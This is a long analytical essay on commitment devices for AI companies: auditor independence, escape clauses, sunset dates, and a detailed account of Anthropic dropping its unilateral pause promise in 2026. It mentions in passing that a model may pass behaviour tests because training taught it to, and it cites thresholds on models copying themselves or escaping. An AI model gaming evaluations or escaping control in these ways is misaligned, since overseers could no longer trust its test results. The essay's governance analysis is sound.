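In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

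That order puts the auditors in place before the standards. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will also look much like Gujarat's before the experiment, but auditors will have fewer other customers to fall back on. An AI auditor who loses one of the accord's six signatories can turn only to the other five, who will hear about the loss, whereas an environmental auditor who lost one plant could still approach hundreds of others.

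A big firm with other business is less exposed to this, but may have other ties. Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models under a commercial partnership. Financial auditing had a similar problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year amid an accounting scandal, and Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

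Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that outsiders have a useful job to do, but thinks it premature to talk of verifying and auditing while the public has to rely on opaque judgement. An auditor checks a claim against a standard, and AI companies do not yet make structured claims about losing control of their models that anyone could confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods of measurement, and a model may do well on a test of its behaviour because its training taught it to pass such tests. If Cotra is right, even an honest auditor could sign a clean report that means little, and companies need to publish more evidence so that researchers can argue about methods.

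### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious lesson from Gujarat is that firms shouldn't choose their own auditors. A public body could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each company at random. Random assignment works best when many evaluators can do the job. If only three organisations can competently test an advanced model, assigning them at random changes little, and lengthening the list lets in weaker ones. The public body also becomes a target for lobbying.

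AI companies could pay a levy in proportion to their revenue into a pooled fund, which would pay evaluators a set fee, so that evaluators would no longer have the firms as customers. The firms would share an interest in keeping the levy low, and they would probably also resist the scheme itself, as the history of credit ratings suggests. Bond issuers generally pay for the ratings on their bonds, and the ratings given before the 2008 financial crisis turned out to be far too generous. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to issuers, but the final law only ordered a study, and issuers still choose their raters.

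Caputo would borrow from independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself with interest from its holdings rather than money from Congress. Caputo suggests that an AI company could similarly protect its internal safety teams from dismissal, have the board ratify their appointment, and set aside money for them that does not depend on the company's growth. Anthropic's trustees could likewise serve one long, nonrenewable term. A rule could also bar them from working for the company for two years after they leave, although some of the best candidates would then decline the role.

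Security of tenure also protects people with bad judgement. A trustee who falls behind the technology in the second year of a ten-year term can stay for eight more. Caputo concedes that protected safety teams would slow a company down and take resources from useful products. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has ruled against similar protections in government, but it did so because they interfere with the president's constitutional powers, which a company's chief executive does not have.

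Guaranteed access to information would end METR's dependence on invitations. A company could sign a contract giving an evaluator access to specified records, staff and models for five years, with an arbitrator to rule on disputed redactions. But each additional person with that access might leak or lose secrets, including material that would help an attacker. People who spend months inside a company also tend to adopt its outlook.

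Keeping enforcers at a distance can protect their independence, but it also leaves them less informed and so more likely to make mistakes. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 models are dangerous. An independent outsider with little information judges 60 percent of models correctly, so it would block 6 of the dangerous ones and 36 of the 90 safe ones. A well-informed evaluator is right 90 percent of the time but reports only two-thirds of the problems it thinks it has found, to stay on good terms with the company. It would also block 6 dangerous models, but only 6 safe ones. On these figures the compromised evaluator does better, and companies would soon have good reason to ignore the outsider. However, the calculation assumes that the evaluator withholds problems at random, when it would more likely withhold those that threatened the company most, perhaps in its most powerful model.

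Several enforcers can make up for one another's weaknesses. If each has a 40 percent chance of catching a breach and they work independently, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one of three will catch it. The bond needed to deter a breach worth $2 billion to the firm would then fall from $5 billion to about $2.6 billion. These figures hold only if the enforcers really are independent. Three evaluators who all rely on the same company report will miss the same things, and each may check less carefully because it assumes the others are checking.

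Giving more enforcers a veto also leads to more mistaken vetoes. If each of the three independently blocked 5 percent of safe releases by mistake, together they would block about 14 percent. A company could reduce these mistakes by letting only one enforcer stop a release and giving the others the power to inspect and publish their findings. The trustees or directors who held the veto would then hear from inspectors the company did not choose, and would have evidence to show employees before asking them to accept a painful decision.

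## What does a binding promise cost when circumstances change?

An enforcer who wrongly blocks a safe release harms the firm and its customers. A correctly enforced promise can do similar damage if circumstances change so that keeping it does more harm than good. Commitment works by "putting a cost on flexibility", as John writes in *When Commitment Fails*, and an AI firm that expects to learn a lot in the next ten years has good reason to want flexibility.

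### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Suppose a firm is considering a promise not to release any model until outside experts have tested it. Let t be the probability that it will later want to skip the tests when it shouldn't, and H the harm if it does. Let s be the probability that the promise will become a mistake, and L the loss from keeping it anyway. If the firm cannot break the promise, and would otherwise always give in to temptation, the promise is worth making when

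tH > sL.

If t is 0.3, H is 100, s is 0.2 and L is 80, the promise prevents an expected harm (tH) of 30 and causes an expected loss (sL) of 16, for a net gain of 14. With the other values unchanged, the promise would stop being worthwhile if s rose above 0.375.

Most of the harm would fall on other people. A firm that counted less than 53 percent of the harm would consider the promise a bad deal unless the trust it gained made up the difference.

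### Adding a referee

An escape clause releases the promisor in stated circumstances. Suppose the firm can ask a referee, such as an arbitrator, to release it, and the referee agrees in 80 percent of the cases where the promise has become a mistake. The expected loss then falls from 16 to 3.2. But the referee will also sometimes release a firm that has merely given in to temptation.

| Arrangement | Expected harm prevented | Expected loss | Net gain |
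|---|---|---|---|
| Promise without an escape clause | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Referee also grants release in 25% of temptations | 22.5 | 3.2 | 19.3 |
| Referee also grants release in 60% of temptations | 12 | 3.2 | 8.8 |

The clause improves the promise only if the referee grants release in fewer than about 43 percent of temptations. If the referee decided by coin toss, the net gain would be 7, half the promise's value without the clause. Even the good referee in the middle row would give about a third of its releases to a firm that should have kept its word.

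Higher stakes require a much more reliable referee. If H were 1,000 instead of 100, the clause would be worth having only if the referee wrongly released the firm in fewer than about 4 percent of temptations. Probably no one could judge the dangers of a new AI model that reliably, so an escape clause suits a promise about routine testing better than one meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### The case for a minimum

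A referee needs facts to check, but sometimes only the promisor knows whether circumstances have changed. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out the best rule for that situation.

In one model, a person divides her income between spending now and saving for later. She does not yet know how badly she will need money now, and she expects to be tempted to spend too much. She will later learn her need but cannot prove it to anyone. In advance, she can only rule out some of her later choices. She would keep every option open if she faced no temptation, and she would fix her savings exactly if she faced no uncertainty. When she faces both, the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving.

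Let θ be her need, and let U(c) and W(k) be the satisfaction she gets from spending c and saving k. Her earlier self wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), but her later self maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below 1 because of temptation. A tempted person with need θ therefore makes the same choices as an untempted person with need θ/β.

For example, suppose β is 0.8 and her need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. If her need is 1, she will behave as though it were 1.25, and nobody can tell that she is exaggerating. If it is above 1.2, she will want to spend more than even the greatest possible need, 1.5, could justify, so there is no reason to let her.

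The best minimum goes further and binds her whenever her need is above 1. The average need in those cases is 1.25, and the minimum is the amount a person with that need would save if she weren't tempted. The table uses an assumed income of 100 and measures satisfaction by the logarithm of spending or saving.

| Need | What she should save | What she would save without a rule | What she saves with the minimum |
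|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 1.25 | 44.4 | 39 | 44.4 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 34.8 | 44.4 |

Under the rule, she still saves too little when her need is 0.5 or 1, and she has to save too much when it is 1.5. Stronger temptation requires a higher minimum, so if β were 0.6, the minimum would rise from 44.4 to 48.3.

Amador and colleagues prove that she can do no better than a minimum if greater needs do not become rare too quickly below the point where the minimum starts to bind. With β at 0.8, a need that is 1 percent greater can be at most about 6 percent less likely. If the likelihood falls faster than that, she can do better by also ruling out some choices in the middle. Some people who would have made those choices then save more and others less, but enough save more to make the change worthwhile.

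The same mathematics applies to governments that like to spend too much and people who ignore how their choices affect their neighbours. An AI firm resembles both, since it may know more than outsiders about how risky its model is and may care less about the harm. The analogy is loose, but it suggests that a promise such as "at least six weeks of outside testing", which leaves the firm free to do more, is better than a fixed schedule for every model.

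The result also depends on need having an upper limit. If extreme needs are common enough, the best rule in the model can be to have no minimum. An AI firm might have to replace a faulty AI system within hours to stop an attack, and a six-week minimum would then be disastrous.

### Escape clauses that require proof

*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds an audit to this kind of model. The decision-maker can choose freely up to a limit. To go beyond it, he must request an audit that reveals his true need, and then gets whatever that need justifies. If audits are cheap enough, this rule is the best possible. It helps people in real need and stops others from pretending to be desperate, because the audit would expose them. It is never best to audit everyone, however cheap audits are.

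Many real rules work this way. Division managers can ask headquarters for more than their budget if they document the project, and pension savers can sometimes withdraw money early if they prove special circumstances. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes the same structure in world trade rules. A government can set any tariff below an agreed cap, but it has to prove its circumstances to exceed it.

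Germany improved the wording of the escape clause in its limit on government deficits. Until 2010 the government could exceed the limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that could describe almost any recession. The clause now covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament has to approve its use along with a plan to pay off the extra debt. An AI firm's clause could let it release an urgent security fix without the usual tests if it completed them within 30 days and withdrew the model if the model failed. The emergency would have to come from outside the firm, because the firm could otherwise create one by promising customers a release date it could not meet.

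The firm could also weaken its promise through a series of small exceptions. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) describes an optimal rule in which the agent can always take a default action or seek approval for one within a range that never includes actions just beyond the default. Applied loosely to AI testing, this rule would let a firm propose a very different procedure but not ask to cut testing from six weeks to five. Small cuts are easy to excuse, and a firm that is only impatient would be likely to ask for them.

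In Halac and Yared's main model, the audit always reveals the truth. No audit of an AI model's risk can yet do that, so an AI firm's escape clause would be only as reliable as whoever judges whether it applies.

### When everyone agrees to release the firm

No contract can provide for everything that might happen, and economists call contracts with such gaps incomplete. In an earlier paper, Halac and Yared make this point about fiscal constitutions, which cannot prescribe a policy for every shock to the economy. The parties usually deal with the gaps by renegotiating, and most long-term commercial contracts change at some point. A firm may also commit itself sooner if it knows that it can adjust the terms later.

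A promise binds a firm very little if everyone who could waive it would later agree to do so. Suppose a firm has promised an investor not to release a certain model. Releasing it would earn the firm 100 but cost the investor 10 and the public 300. The firm can offer the investor 40 to cancel the promise. If the investor accepts and the firm releases the model, the firm gains a net 60 and the investor a net 30, while the public, which has no say in the contract, loses 300.

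Renegotiation can weaken a penalty as well. Suppose a firm must forfeit $100 million if it misses a testing deadline. After a miss, the other party may prefer a new date and a quick payment of $20 million to a long lawsuit. If the firm expects this, it will treat the penalty as only $20 million from the start.

The parties might want to rule out renegotiation in advance. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argues that both can gain from being held to their original contract, even if both later want to change it. She suggests that contract law could do more to make this possible. Courts have generally let parties change any part of their contract, including a clause that forbids changes. According to Schmitz (2005), some economists argue that parties often cannot commit themselves not to renegotiate, while others propose institutional changes that would let them.

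A firm can get around this problem by requiring the consent of someone who would refuse to release it from its promise. Ideally, that person would lose something only if the firm escaped a good promise. A public official or a trust that owns no shares in the firm comes closer to this ideal than an investor does, though neither fits perfectly.

The balance of power between the parties can also change. People often modify commercial contracts because one side has become stronger, not because either side has new information. A young laboratory that badly needs its partners when it makes a promise may be the stronger party ten years later.

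### Triggers, delays and sunset dates

A firm can build flexibility into a promise by committing to act only if a stated event happens. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, recommends this because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to respond to a particular warning sign. One of its examples is a promise to stop deploying a model once it has demonstrably tried to escape. Such a promise requires little of the firm if the warning sign never appears. But somebody has to decide what counts as an attempt to escape, and a firm that runs its own tests may be slow to look for one.

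A delay before any change takes effect does not need a referee to decide whether the change is justified. Suppose that the firm has to wait three months to drop its testing promise, that 70 percent of temptations to drop it pass within that time, and that the harm from a mistaken promise is spread evenly over a year. In the earlier example, the delay would prevent 21 of the 30 in expected harm and cause a loss of 4, for a net gain of 17, compared with 14 for a promise with no way out. The delay would be worse than that promise if fewer than 60 percent of temptations passed within the three months, which could happen if competition persisted.

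Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which ties safeguards to what the company's models can do, requires the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a change, but lets the company publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

A sunset date ends a promise unless someone renews it. The right date depends on how quickly the promise is likely to become a mistake. If the chance of this is 5 percent a year, and a mistaken promise stays mistaken, s will pass the break-even point of 0.375 in the tenth year. At 20 percent a year, s will pass it in the third. A promise to use a particular test therefore needs a much earlier sunset date than a promise to let outsiders do the testing.

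A sunset date lets a firm escape its promise by doing nothing, perhaps just when the temptation is greatest. In 2004 the US Congress let a federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapse this way, ten years after passing it. A firm could instead schedule a review and keep the promise in force unless an outside enforcer agreed to change it, so that the firm would have to make a case for dropping it.

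### Promises that depend on rivals

When one firm's restraint would achieve little by itself, AI Lab Watch suggests that the firm promise to act if it is assured that all the other leading firms will do the same, and that it explain what would count as assurance. The firm then avoids the heavy disadvantage of holding back alone.

But a condition that covers everyone is hard to meet. If a firm has five rivals and each has an independent 80 percent chance of joining, the chance that all five will join is 33 percent, and the chance that at least four will is 74 percent. Requiring only four makes the promise much more likely to take effect, but the fifth rival might cause the disaster.

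The firms must also be able to check on one another. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought a credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, said that the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field did not yet exist. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

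In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in what AI models can do, and leaders of rival companies made similar statements. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depend on cooperation and, to some extent, regulation. As long as nobody can verify a slowdown, a firm gives up almost nothing by promising to slow down if everyone else verifiably does.

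It also matters who decides whether a promise's condition holds. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if necessary while it is clearly ahead of its competitors, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because the test is Anthropic's own belief, the company can in effect set the date on which the promise expires.

### What each device makes costly

Every commitment device makes some mistakes more expensive than others.

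| Device | What undoing the promise requires | Mistake it makes costly |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The firm's own decision, and a loss of trust | Dropping a bad promise for good reasons that outsiders do not believe |
| Bond | Paying the money, or getting the other party to waive it | Making a promise so vague or strict that an honest firm loses its money |
| Escrow | Meeting the release conditions, or getting everyone in the contract to agree | Choosing the wrong conditions, especially if the asset is secret information that nobody can take back |
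| Supermajority | Winning the required vote, or leaving through a merger or move that the clause does not cover | Protecting a bad rule that benefits a minority large enough to block changes |
| Unamendable term | A new interpretation by a court, or a new company without the term | Almost any error in the wording |
| Outside enforcer | The enforcer's consent, or new people in the role | Choosing people who are too easily persuaded or too stubborn |

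A bond limits the cost of a mistaken promise, because the firm can pay the bond and abandon the promise. If keeping the promise would cost the firm 80 and the bond is 40, the firm loses only 40, which goes to whoever receives the bond. But the firm can also pay 40 to escape a promise that still makes sense. An unamendable term has the opposite problem, because it leaves a firm that has made an honest mistake with no easy way to correct it.

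### Rules that go out of date

The danger of entrenching a mistake is unusually high in AI because the technology changes quickly. Anthropic's first safety policy, adopted in September 2023, called for comprehensive tests every three months. Thirteen months later the company extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. It also dropped a requirement that testers use 1 percent of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities, since specific methods can become outdated.

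If Anthropic had put these rules in its charter and required an 80 percent vote to change them, it might still be running tests that its staff considered inferior. But this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted more freedom, and most firms would probably find their own rules clumsy after a year.

A badly worded rule can also become too weak. Suppose a firm promises outside tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If better methods each year halve the power needed for a given level of ability, after five years the firm can build an equally capable model with one thirty-second of the power. It could release that model untested without breaking its promise.

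Vaguer wording lasts longer but is harder to enforce. Anthropic now says that specific lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid", and it prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument that its models are safe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company can change the policy at any time, so the arrangement depends on trust.

A firm could entrench only the parts of a promise that it expects to last, such as who must approve a release and what evidence they can demand. It could put the technical details in a separate document that an outside enforcer can help update. In its June proposals for AI regulation, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the field of evaluating and governing advanced AI is young and that it was more confident about some of its ideas than others. A firm with such doubts should be slow to make the ideas it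 is less sure of permanent.

A firm could also let its board tighten a safety rule by an ordinary vote but require outside consent to loosen it. The firm could then respond quickly to new dangers, although rules that no longer did any good could pile up. Whether a change loosens a rule is also not always obvious. Anthropic's move from hurried tests every three months to more thorough ones every six could count as tightening or loosening, so someone outside the firm would have to decide which it was.

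## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic did not change its main safety promise when it switched from testing every three months to every six. Since September 2023, the company had promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, less than nine months before it announced that it had met one of the most serious thresholds in its policy.

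### The promise of 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) borrowed the idea of numbered levels from the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a set of dangerous abilities with the precautions required for them. Anthropic classified its models as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks it would need to do to copy itself and survive without human help.

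Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever a model's capabilities outpaced the precautions required for them. It would test a model each time its effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and it aimed to design the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be at only about two-thirds of that level. If a model triggered a test before the precautions were ready, Anthropic had to stop training until they were, unless it concluded that the test was too cautious and wrote a better one.

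Anthropic foresaw some of the pressure it would face. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it ruled out using competitors as an excuse, because a catastrophic risk from their models would not justify one from its own. Its announcement presented the promise to pause as an incentive to solve safety problems, since solving them would unlock further progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the promise as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

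The board could change any of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto, as long as the company published the new version before it took effect. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported to the board and the trust every quarter on whether the company was following the policy. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, Anthropic could loosen the rules substantially after consulting governments. Nobody outside the company could order a pause or collect a penalty, so the promise depended on Anthropic's reputation and the board's willingness to keep it.

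Anthropic began loosening the details of its policy within about a year. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and loosened the schedule. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it reduced the kinds of insider theft its security had to stop. It had a plausible reason each time, and in the May version it still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

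### What changed in February 2026

The third version took effect on February 24, 2026, and split the policy into two parts. One part sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other recommends what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The promise to pause belonged with these recommendations, so it now applies only in a few situations that depend on rivals.

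| Question | 2023 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards are not ready for a dangerous model? | Stop training or delay release | Report the risk, and delay only if certain conditions about rivals hold |
| Can rivals' behaviour justify going ahead? | Only in an extreme emergency | Yes, if the board and the trust approve the risk report |
| What safety work must the company do? | Meet the requirements for each level | Keep its existing ASL-3 protections, and pursue public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
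| Who can change the policy? | The board, after consulting the trust | The same |

Anthropic lists its public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on them. Every three to six months, it also has to publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It kept the Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel for staff to report breaches, and promised a yearly outside check on whether it had followed the main procedures.

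As the second row of the table shows, the trustees can block the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous. The trust did not have this power in 2023. In April 2026 the trustees also gained the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. But the board could remove these powers by rewriting the policy, which requires consulting the trustees but not getting their approval.

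### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) wrote that the old policy had some successes. It had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months.

However, it was much harder than Anthropic had expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they had moved slowly. Finally, it doubted that any company could meet the requirements for the highest levels alone, citing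 a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible."

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had pressed for the change for about a year, gave his reasons the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected some readers to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast," but argued that they were mistaken to think the policy had ever bound Anthropic in this way. Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also thought the old rule distorted incentives. If admitting that a model is dangerous could force a company to stop work, the company is under pressure to declare that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the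 research institute GovAI, notes the same incentive.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and that wrongly denying this would cost it $10 billion. Denial then has an expected cost of $4 billion. If declaring the threshold crossed means a pause that costs $6 billion, the company will be tempted to deny it. If a declaration means only extra reports that cost $100 million, the company will make one.

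Anthropic's own record gives this some support. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like." The statement also fits a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic dropped the promise because keeping it would soon have hurt the company.

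### The critics

Karnofsky is right about the board's formal power, but Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the promise anyway. It called the 2023 policy a public commitment and described the main requirements as "difficult, binding constraints." One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic's employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer promises and invited the commenter to hold the company to it. This is one person's memory, and the commenter made an exception for Karnofsky. Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had himself written a report on "if-then" commitments of this kind.

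Mowshowitz says Anthropic abandoned many promises, including the one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made those promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

The criticism reached a much wider audience on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges." *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Center specifically cited the loss of the unilateral commitments to pause. The Center also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills,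 and of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize for work on the economics of contracts.

The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the February revision with a long explanation of what had gone wrong. The signatures also show how widely people distrust the company, not how closely they have studied its policy. But Anthropic itself acknowledges the central fact, that it gave up the unilateral commitment. The company does not appear to have answered the statement directly. The criticism also did not stop its share offering from becoming the largest ever, so investors did not visibly penalize it for any damage to its reputation from dropping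 the promise.

### The threshold of November 2026

The policy's threshold for automated research is meant to identify when AI starts to dramatically speed up its own development. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes *or expects* AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

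Anthropic had revised this definition in April and again in July. The July revision clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes.

In early November, Anthropic amended its share-offering prospectus to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it published a safety assessment of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both judgements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

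Once crossing the threshold no longer meant a possible halt, Anthropic declared it crossed before any released model had clearly done so. This is the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's argument about incentives, though Anthropic had become more candid partly because it had less to lose by being candid.

At that point, the policy required an outside review rather than a pause. The review applied to any Risk Report that covered such models and left out information a safety researcher would consider important. For this threshold, Anthropic also planned to keep complete logs of its critical development work, check Claude's behavior more systematically, and pursue ambitious security projects, which it had launched by April. METR had already begun to review Anthropic's reports. The recommendations for the industry go much further. They call for a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor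 the developer's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe, a standard Anthropic has not promised to meet on its own.

Before February, dramatic acceleration of AI research was also a threshold, with its own required safeguards. The definitions have changed, so nobody can be sure that the old promise would have stopped Anthropic in November. But it would have required the company to show that the safeguards were ready.

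Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as making clear that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down on its own. He adds that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

On November 30, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). No rule in the policy appears to have required this. The company had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and it is equally free to resume. The 2023 promise also covered training, but a pause in general release need not stop training or internal use, which matter most for a threshold about automated research.

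### Learning or temptation?

Anthropic gained from the February change because it no longer had to stop work unilaterally. The remaining tests are whether its reasons for the change rested on new evidence and whether the policy's writers had foreseen those reasons.

| Anthropic's reason | New evidence? | Foreseen in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| The thresholds are too ambiguous | Yes, from more than two years of testing | Partly, since the policy admitted that testing was in its infancy |
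| Governments have not acted | Yes | Apparently not, since Anthropic hoped they would |
| One company cannot build the strongest safeguards | Some, including the RAND report | Yes, by the company's own account |
| A lone pause could let careless rivals set the pace | No, since Anthropic said this had "not yet arisen" | Yes, and the policy rejected rivals' models as an excuse |

Anthropic seems to have learned something real from the ambiguity, but ambiguity is a reason to write better tests or to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. It does not explain why a company that knows its safeguards are inadequate should be free to continue. The difficulty of building safeguards is an even weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, which was meant for exactly the case in which Anthropic could not build them in time.

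The remaining reason is competition. Anthropic may well be right that the world would be less safe if it stopped and less careful developers did not. But competition was the most predictable pressure it faced, and Karnofsky says the old policy already allowed for revision if rivals refused to make similar commitments. Anthropic could have waited for rivals to refuse and then made its case, but it removed the promise in advance. On balance, the company learned something about measurement and gave in to temptation over the pause. The people involved may have been entirely sincere, but they also had money at stake. Karnofsky, for example, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

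### Would another device have held?

A short delay would probably have changed little, because Karnofsky had already argued for the revision for about a year. With three months' notice, the old promise would have expired in May, before Anthropic met the threshold in November. More than eight and a half months' notice would have kept the promise in force until then, and the company would have had to keep it or break it openly.

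An outside veto could have made more difference, depending on who held it. The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board that approved the change, and it is not known to have objected, so trustees with a veto might have approved the change too. A more sceptical enforcer could have accepted the new tests and reports but kept the pause until Anthropic showed that a competitor was forcing it to give the pause up. Under the escape-clause calculation, with stakes this high, such an enforcer would have to be very hard to fool.

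If Anthropic had made its 2023 promise conditional on what rivals did, it would have had less to withdraw, and fewer people might have felt misled. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead, or if every competitor close to building one has shown that its own models are safe and Anthropic has not yet matched them. But these conditions leave a large gap, because neither is met when rivals are close behind and their safeguards are doubtful.
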